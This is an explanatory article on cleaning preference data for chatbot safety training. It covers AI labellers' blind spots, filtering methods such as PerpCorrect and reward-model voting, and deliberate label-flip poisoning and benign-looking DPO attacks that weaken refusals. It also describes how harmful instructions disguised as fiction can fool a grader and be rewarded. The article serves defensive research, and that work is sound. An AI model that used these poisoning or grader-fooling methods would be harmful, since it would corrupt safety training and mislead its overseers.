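The strongest argument for written rules is that developers can correct them. Human annotators can interpret the same instructions differently, and a developer who finds a gap in the instructions may have to discard months of labelling. Mu and colleagues found that some annotators preferred responses about self-harm that gave a US hotline number, which would not help users in other countries. With an AI labeller, a developer can add a rule about hotline numbers and rescore every response.

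Consistency becomes a weakness when the AI labeller is wrong. Suppose five annotators each have a 30% chance of missing a harmful request disguised as fiction, and their mistakes are independent. A majority of them will miss it 16% of the time. An AI labeller that always misses this disguise will give the same wrong label even if it labels the request five times.

In the example with three rules, the chatbot could put the instructions for reading the partner's messages into a short story, and the grader could mistakenly give only a 10% probability that the response provides the requested help. The total would then rise from −0.86 to 3.49, above the 3.24 for the polite refusal, and reinforcement learning would reward the story every time the chatbot wrote one.

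AI labellers make errors of this kind. In their review of earlier work, Lyu and Rahmani cite a 2026 study by Norman and colleagues, which found that two AI judges in commercial use gave nearly the same verdicts when asked again but were strongly biased by the order of the responses. They also cite Schwinn and colleagues, who found that AI judges of harmfulness can do little better than chance on the unusual responses that attacks produce. Repeating a question is a useful check on people, but it would not reveal either problem.

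A second AI model can catch some errors. When Lyu and Rahmani had two other language models describe the prompts, one reversed 46 of the 465 labels and the other reversed 40. People could review those pairs first. But models trained on similar data may miss the same errors.

The policy can also be wrong even if the AI labeller applies it perfectly. Lyu and Rahmani used a program to prove that no two of their rules can give conflicting verdicts, but their definitions classify topics by subject rather than risk. A question about how to dispose of old medicines safely would count as sensitive because it concerns drugs, and it would also count as a request for a method. The rules would then label a refusal as justified and a useful answer as harmful compliance. They also leave 476 of the 5,120 possible combinations of answers without a verdict.

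Written rules make such a mistake easier to find, because anyone can read them and work through an example. To find the AI labeller's own mistakes, people still have to label a sample independently. That sample needs enough examples of each sensitive topic and each type of disguise to reveal mistakes concentrated in one of them. In the audit, a random sample of 20 prompts would have contained only about two of the harmful self-harm prompts, and would have had roughly a 43% chance of including none of the eight that the model failed to classify.

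## Can bad preference pairs be found and removed before training?

Automatic filters can find many wrong labels, and training on the remaining pairs often raises a chatbot's win rate. Few researchers have measured whether this filtering also makes the chatbot harder to jailbreak. Most filters flag a pair when its label contradicts a model's scores, so they catch obvious mistakes more easily than disguised harm, which can mislead models as well as people.

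### When reward models contradict the label

A pair looks suspicious if a reward model gives the rejected response a higher score than the chosen one. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality*, trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, varying only the order of the data. For each pair, they subtracted the rejected response's score from the chosen one's and averaged the result across the ten models. The average was negative for about 25% of the training pairs, even though the models had trained on those labels.

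In one such pair, a user asked how to study for a test, and the annotator chose "That's a tough one" over a paragraph of sensible advice. The average gap was −5.86. In another pair, a refusal to reveal a singer's home address scored 9.16 higher than a response that offered it.

The researchers then had GPT-4 relabel separate validation pairs, which they sorted by gap into groups of 500. GPT-4's label matched the original on 16.4% of pairs in the group with the lowest gaps, 54.4% in the group closest to zero and 95.6% in the group with the highest gaps. Flipping every label in the lowest group would raise agreement with GPT-4 to 83.6%. Flipping those in the group closest to zero would lower it to 45.6%, so a label with a slightly negative gap is doubtful but should not be flipped for that reason alone.

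Wang and colleagues replace each label with the probability that it is right, based on the gap. That probability is 0.3% for a gap of −5.86 and about 50% for a gap near zero.

This check can miss mistakes that most annotators make, such as overlooking harm disguised as fiction, because all ten reward models may learn them. The nearest-neighbour method has the same weakness, because similar texts will have the same wrong label.

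### PerpCorrect and unusual perplexity

Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under a language model. If the model gives every token a probability of one quarter, the perplexity is 4. Kong, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Perplexity-aware Correction for Robust Alignment with Noisy Preferences*, use it to find flipped labels. Their method, PerpCorrect, calculates for each pair

$$d = \log \text{PPL}(x,y_w) - \log \text{PPL}(x,y_l),$$

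where $\text{PPL}(x,y)$ is the perplexity of the prompt and response together. A high $d$ marks a suspect pair, because the response labelled as better is the less probable one. Suppose that a model trained to refuse gives a refusal a perplexity of 4 and harmful instructions a perplexity of 8. With the correct label, $d$ is −0.69. With the labels swapped, it is +0.69.

An untrained model's perplexities do not separate good labels from bad ones, so PerpCorrect first trains a surrogate, a separate copy of the language model used only for cleaning:

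1. Train the surrogate with DPO on about 50 pairs whose labels people have checked.
2. Calculate $d$ for every pair in the noisy dataset, and fit two mirror-image bell curves to the results. The curve centred below zero represents correct labels, and the one above zero represents flipped labels.
3. Add the pairs with the lowest $d$ to the checked pairs, along with those with the highest $d$ after swapping their labels. Train the surrogate again, and repeat with more pairs each time.
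4. Swap the labels of all pairs above the point where the two curves cross, using the round in which the curves overlap least.

Repeating the training matters because the curves overlap at first. If 20% of labels are flipped and the centres of the curves are two standard deviations apart, the best threshold still leaves about 11% of labels wrong. At four standard deviations, it leaves 1.7%.

Kong and colleagues randomly flipped labels in HH_Golden and trained Llama 2 7B on the altered data. The table shows reward accuracy, a measure of how well the trained model ranks the responses in held-out pairs.

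| Method | 10% flips | 20% flips | 30% flips | 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 92.5% | 82.6% | 68.5% | 53.2% |
| rDPO | 96.7% | 95.2% | 93.9% | 90.5% |
| PerpCorrect, then DPO | 97.5% | 96.2% | 95.5% | 94.9% |

On OASST1, a more varied dataset, PerpCorrect kept a smaller model's accuracy at 68.5% with 40% of labels flipped, while accuracy with rDPO, a noise-tolerant loss, fell to 45.2%. Cleaning the data can therefore work where such a loss fails. Cleaning has less room to help when few labels are flipped, and adding PerpCorrect to rDPO slightly lowered accuracy on HH_Golden with 10% and 20% of labels flipped.

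The method depends on having enough checked pairs. With 40% of labels flipped, accuracy was 81.4% with 10 checked pairs and 95.4% with 50. The researchers also acknowledge that training the surrogate repeatedly is slow.

These experiments used randomly flipped labels and did not test jailbreaks. If the checked pairs contain only undisguised requests, the surrogate might still assign lower perplexity to a harmful answer written as a story than to a refusal. PerpCorrect would then flip a correct label and mark the harmful answer as preferred. Including disguised requests among the 50 checked pairs might help, but nobody appears to have tested this.

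### Thirteen cleaning methods compared

In *Clean First, Align Later* (NeurIPS 2025), Yeh and Li introduced PrefCleanBench, a benchmark for methods of cleaning preference data. They cleaned four datasets with 13 methods, trained Llama 3 8B on each cleaned version with DPO, and compared the resulting models with the same model trained on the original data. The table shows the average score a separate reward model gave the chatbots' responses.

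| Pairs the method selects | Treatment | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| GPT-4o scores the rejected response higher | Remove | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| GPT-4o scores the rejected response higher | Flip | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |
| Smallest gaps under reward models trained on the dataset | Remove | 6.33 | 3.89 | 6.48 | 6.53 |
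| Smallest gaps under reward models trained on the dataset | Flip | 5.25 | 4.11 | 6.13 | 5.21 |
| All six public reward models contradict the label | Remove | 6.28 | 4.05 | 3.27 | 5.21 |
| All six public reward models contradict the label | Flip | 6.84 | 4.02 | 3.20 | 5.37 |
| Most of the six contradict the label | Remove | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Most of the six contradict the label | Flip | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
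| Simple prompts | Remove | 6.72 | 4.00 | 7.03 | 6.52 |
| Prompts on topics already covered | Remove | 6.77 | 3.91 | 7.17 | 6.68 |
| Chosen response too easy, or unrelated to the prompt | Remove | 3.97 | 3.84 | 6.24 | 5.83 |
| Smallest difference in difficulty between the responses | Remove | 5.82 | 3.99 | 7.11 | 6.75 |
| Smallest difference in difficulty between the responses | Flip | 5.33 | 4.07 | 5.23 | 5.50 |

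Removing pairs that a majority of six reward models contradicted was the only method that raised the reward score on all four datasets. GPT-4o rated the resulting chatbot's responses better or equal in 65% to 77% of comparisons. These rates overstate the benefit of cleaning because they count ties as wins, so a chatbot that was no better would still score above 50%. On UltraFeedback, all 13 methods exceeded 50% by this measure, but only three raised the reward score, one of them by 0.005.

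The majority method also raised the reward score in most other settings. Across eight training algorithms, including DPO and rDPO, the score rose in 30 of 32 combinations of algorithm and dataset. With DPO on five base models, it rose in 15 of 20 combinations of model and dataset, including all ten that used HH-RLHF or PKU-SafeRLHF. But neither the reward score nor the comparison by GPT-4o measures resistance to jailbreaks.

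Removing pairs usually worked better than flipping them. Five methods were tested both ways on the four datasets, giving 20 comparisons. Removal had the higher reward score in 16 of these. On GPT-4o's judgements, it did better in 14, worse in five and equally well in one. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the majority vote scored 8.48 with removal and 3.18 with flipping, compared with 6.32 for uncleaned data.

Flipping a pair's label repairs it only if the annotator picked the wrong one of two usable responses. If both are harmful, flipping rewards a different harmful response. In an earlier study, an AI judge rated both responses harmful in 82% of pairs in PKU-SafeRLHF. Yeh and Li also read 50 of the pairs that the majority had flagged in HelpSteer2. Many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request for product descriptions without any product data, and some had correct labels.

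Their explanation for the success of voting is less convincing. They argue that a single judge keeps about half of the pairs with two harmful responses, while six reward models tend to split and so remove more of them. But voting removes a pair only if at least four of the six models contradict its label. If each model chose at random, the vote would remove only 34% of these pairs, compared with 50% for a single judge. Voting may help for another reason, such as removing fewer good pairs by mistake.

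On PKU-SafeRLHF, removing the pairs that all six models contradicted lowered the score to 3.27, but removing those pairs and others that only a majority contradicted raised it to 8.48. This is hard to explain by the quality of the removed pairs alone, so differences between individual training runs may be large.

The best amount to remove also varied. Yeh and Li reported that it was 20% to 30%, but one method did best on PKU-SafeRLHF at 10%. For the methods based on reward gaps or differences in difficulty, Yeh and Li tried four amounts and reported the best result, which favours those methods in the comparison.

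### Influence on a validation set

A correct label does not guarantee that a pair is useful. Influence methods instead estimate whether training on a pair would improve the model's performance on a trusted validation set. A small training step on pair $i$ moves the model's parameters against the gradient of that pair's loss, $\nabla \ell_i$. If $\eta$ is the size of the step, the validation loss $L$ changes by approximately

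$$-\eta\,\nabla L \cdot \nabla \ell_i.$$

The influence score is the dot product $\nabla L \cdot \nabla \ell_i$. It is positive when the gradients for the validation set and the pair point in similar directions, and negative when they point in opposite directions.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, presented at ICLR in 2026, that pairs with medium influence scores were better for training than pairs with the highest or lowest scores. They split 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs into thirds by influence score and continued training two small models on each third. The lowest third made the models worse at ranking test pairs. With the highest third, the test loss fell at first and then rose, a sign of overfitting. Only the middle third improved the models steadily. The researchers therefore use a truncated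 influence function to discard pairs at both extremes.

Calculating the exact influence of those 5,000 pairs took about ten hours on one high-end chip for a model with 1 billion parameters. A faster substitute took five minutes. It measures how much easier a pair becomes for a copy of the model trained on the validation set, and how strongly the current model already prefers the chosen response. It keeps the pairs that fall in the middle range on both measures.

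The table shows win rates on general instructions against the same models before DPO. Each selection method kept 64% of the pairs.

| Pairs used for DPO | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| All | 78.4% | 63.9% |
| Random selection | 75.9% | 64.1% |
| Selected by GPT-4 scores | 81.1% | 63.8% |
| Selected by an outside reward model | 83.8% | 69.4% |
| Selected by the cheap influence measure | 87.1% | 71.5% |
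| Only the pairs that the influence measure discarded | 61.2% | 58.3% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that a pair's value depends on the model being trained, and that a pair can help one model and harm another. Selecting pairs with GPT-4 helped Llama but not Qwen, which supports the first claim. The influence measure also selected more similar sets of pairs for models from the same family than for models from different families. The evidence that a particular pair helps one model and harms another is indirect, because they estimated the effects of individual pairs and retrained models only on groups of pairs.

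Which pairs should be removed inevitably depends partly on the model being trained, because DPO gives little weight to pairs that the model already ranks correctly. A dataset cleaned for one model may therefore need checking again for a newer one.

Which pairs count as valuable depends on the validation set. If the set contains only ordinary questions, a pair that teaches a chatbot to refuse a disguised harmful request would score low. To select pairs for jailbreak resistance, a developer would need validation pairs with disguised harmful requests and with harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

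Content filters recognise only the categories of harm their developers defined in advance, as Pan, Shi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution*. Tracing harmful behaviour to training data can also avoid this weakness. In *Concept Influence*, which used instruction data instead of preference pairs, a model trained on the "safest" 5% of examples followed instructions as well as one trained on all of them, and showed substantially less harmful behaviour.

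### Votes by several checkers

Several checkers can outvote one checker's mistake. Suppose that five checkers examine each pair, that each passes a bad pair 20% of the time, and that their errors are independent. If at least four must approve a pair, the probability that a bad one gets through is

$$5(0.2)^4(0.8) + (0.2)^5 = 0.7\%.$$

If each checker passes a good pair 90% of the time, the same rule keeps 92% of good pairs.

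More bad pairs get through if the checkers share a blind spot. Suppose one in ten bad pairs contains harm disguised in a way that all five checkers miss, but each checker still passes 20% of bad pairs overall. Testing the checkers individually would give the same results as before, but 10.1% of bad pairs would now get through, 15 times as many, and nearly all of them would be the disguised ones.

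| Approvals needed | Bad pairs kept, independent errors | Bad pairs kept, shared blind spot | Good pairs kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 5.8% | 11.0% | 99.1% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.7% | 10.1% | 91.9% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.03% | 10.0% | 59.0% |

Requiring more approvals barely reduces the number of disguised pairs, but it removes many more good ones. These can include the pairs a chatbot most needs. For example, if each checker recognises only half of the good pairs about disguised requests, the four-of-five rule keeps just 19% of them.

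In *MAVERICK*, Dong, Yao and Dong (2026) prove that having several checkers vote on a language model's outputs can reduce false alarms and missed errors at once, if the checkers' errors are independent. They recommend giving checkers different evidence, thresholds and criteria. A developer can test for independence on preference pairs known to be bad. If two checkers each miss 20% of these pairs and their errors are independent, both should miss the same pair about 4% of the time. A much higher rate indicates a shared weakness.

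*Fault-Tolerant Preference Alignment via Multi-Agent Verification* has separate AI checkers for factuality, safety, ethics and trustworthiness vote on preference data. In tests on Qwen2 7B, the method reduced over-refusal and made training more robust to noisy labels, but stricter voting worsened results on some tasks, including in factual coverage. If only the safety checker can recognise a particular harm, the other three checkers could outvote it under a majority rule. Giving the safety checker a veto would avoid this, but would also remove every pair it rejects by mistake.

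### Deliberately false labels

Some false labels are deliberate. Attackers use them to corrupt the chatbot, and some annotators misreport their preferences to help a response they favour win. *PoisonBench* (2025) found that deliberately false preference data does more damage as its share of the dataset grows, and that larger models are not always more resistant.

*Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) proposes Trim-K DPO, a defence that removes the $K$ pairs whose labels would do the most damage if someone had flipped them. It does not try to identify which labels are actually false.

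The method relies on a simplified chatbot that describes each response by a fixed list of numbers, its features. Let $v$ be the difference between the features of the chosen and rejected responses, and $z$ the gap between their scores on the scale of the DPO loss. A correct label pushes the parameters along $v$ with strength $\beta(1-\sigma(z))$, and a flipped label pushes them the opposite way with strength $\beta\sigma(z)$. The total change from a flip therefore has size

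$$\beta(1-\sigma(z))\lVert v\rVert + \beta\sigma(z)\lVert v\rVert = \beta\lVert v\rVert.$$

The gap $z$ cancels out, so this number doesn't change during training or depend on which response the label favours. A developer can therefore calculate it for every pair before training, and an attacker cannot hide a pair by flipping its label.

For example, a dataset might contain ten preference pairs, two with impact scores of 1.8 and 1.6 and eight with scores of 0.5. An attacker who flips the labels of the first two can shift the average push on the parameters by 0.34. If Trim-K removes those two pairs, an attacker who flips two of the remaining eight can shift it by at most 0.125. However, Trim-K also discards a fifth of the data, even if every label was correct.

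The researchers tested Trim-K on 160,000 pairs from a dataset of Reddit comments, 30% of them with flipped labels, and measured how far the resulting model was from one trained on clean data. When the flipped labels were on the highest-impact pairs, Trim-K reduced the distance from 0.155 to 0.018. A softer version, which lowers the weight of those pairs instead of deleting them, reduced it to 0.064.

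Trim-K helped much less against an attack aimed at a specific outcome. With an added penalty that keeps the model near its starting point, Trim-K reduced the distance from 0.130 to 0.118. When the attacker flipped fewer labels, the loss of clean data and the effect of the penalty could outweigh its benefit.

Trim-K's guarantee holds only if $K$ is at least the number of false labels, but a larger $K$ removes more good data. Records of who labelled each pair could help in choosing $K$. For example, if no annotator labels more than 1% of 100,000 pairs, a $K$ of 2,000 covers any two dishonest annotators.

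The method may be a poor fit for safety data. A refusal and a full set of harmful instructions differ greatly, so pairs containing both may have high impact scores and be among the first removed. Yet Guan and colleagues found that pairs with one safe and one unsafe response gave the best protection against jailbreaks. Yang and colleagues tested mainly simplified models and ran only preliminary experiments on small, more flexible ones, so the method's effect on a chatbot's safety is unknown.

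According to *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs*, a few harmless-looking preference pairs can weaken a chatbot's refusals, so checking the content of each pair is not enough to find all the bad ones.

### Testing the model before and after each batch

A developer can catch some of what the filters miss by comparing the chatbot before and after it trains on new data. Recent work on Olmo, a family of open models from the research institute Ai2, shows why this comparison is necessary. According to Ai2, preference training improved Olmo's general abilities but made it more likely to comply with harmful requests, including some presented as fiction or hypothetical scenarios.

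The interpretability company Goodfire traced part of this change to pairs in which the chosen response encouraged compliance and the rejected one discouraged it. These came from Dolci, a public dataset of about 260,000 pairs. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* reports that training other models on Dolci and a similar dataset, Tulu 3, also improved general performance but weakened resistance to certain harmful requests. *Where do LLM values come from* reports the same pattern in Olmo 3 7B, which became safer when it learned from example responses and less safe after DPO.

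Tests that use only plain harmful requests can miss such a change. In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Aranguri and Xiao tested an earlier Olmo model on 120 harmful prompts, with 100 responses to each. Harmful answers rose sharply after DPO, but only when the prompt also contained a distracting element.

A useful test includes several kinds of jailbreak, plain harmful requests, and prompts that measure over-refusal. The developer should use the same attacks, number of attempts and judge for both versions of the model, and switch off any filters outside it. The test should also include some attacks that were not used to choose the training data, so that it can reveal weaknesses the data filters were not designed to find.

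Small test sets can miss a real loss of jailbreak resistance. If attack success rises from 10% to 12% on 500 requests, the margin of error on the difference is about four points, so the rise could be chance. With 5,000 requests, the margin is just over one point. Training each version more than once would also show how much the results vary when the data stays the same.

If a new batch of preference pairs lowers attack success but raises over-refusal, adding harmless examples might help. If the batch raises attack success, the next step is to search for the pairs responsible.

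After removing the suspect pairs, the developer should train and test again to check that the problem is gone. In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, researchers tried to remove unwanted habits from an Olmo model by filtering the example responses used to train it. For most habits, though not for refusal, standard methods for choosing what to remove did no better than random selection. One habit was telling users that their feelings are valid. Fewer than 0.2% of the examples contained the relevant words, but removing the 10% that each method ranked as most responsible did not make the model say it any less.
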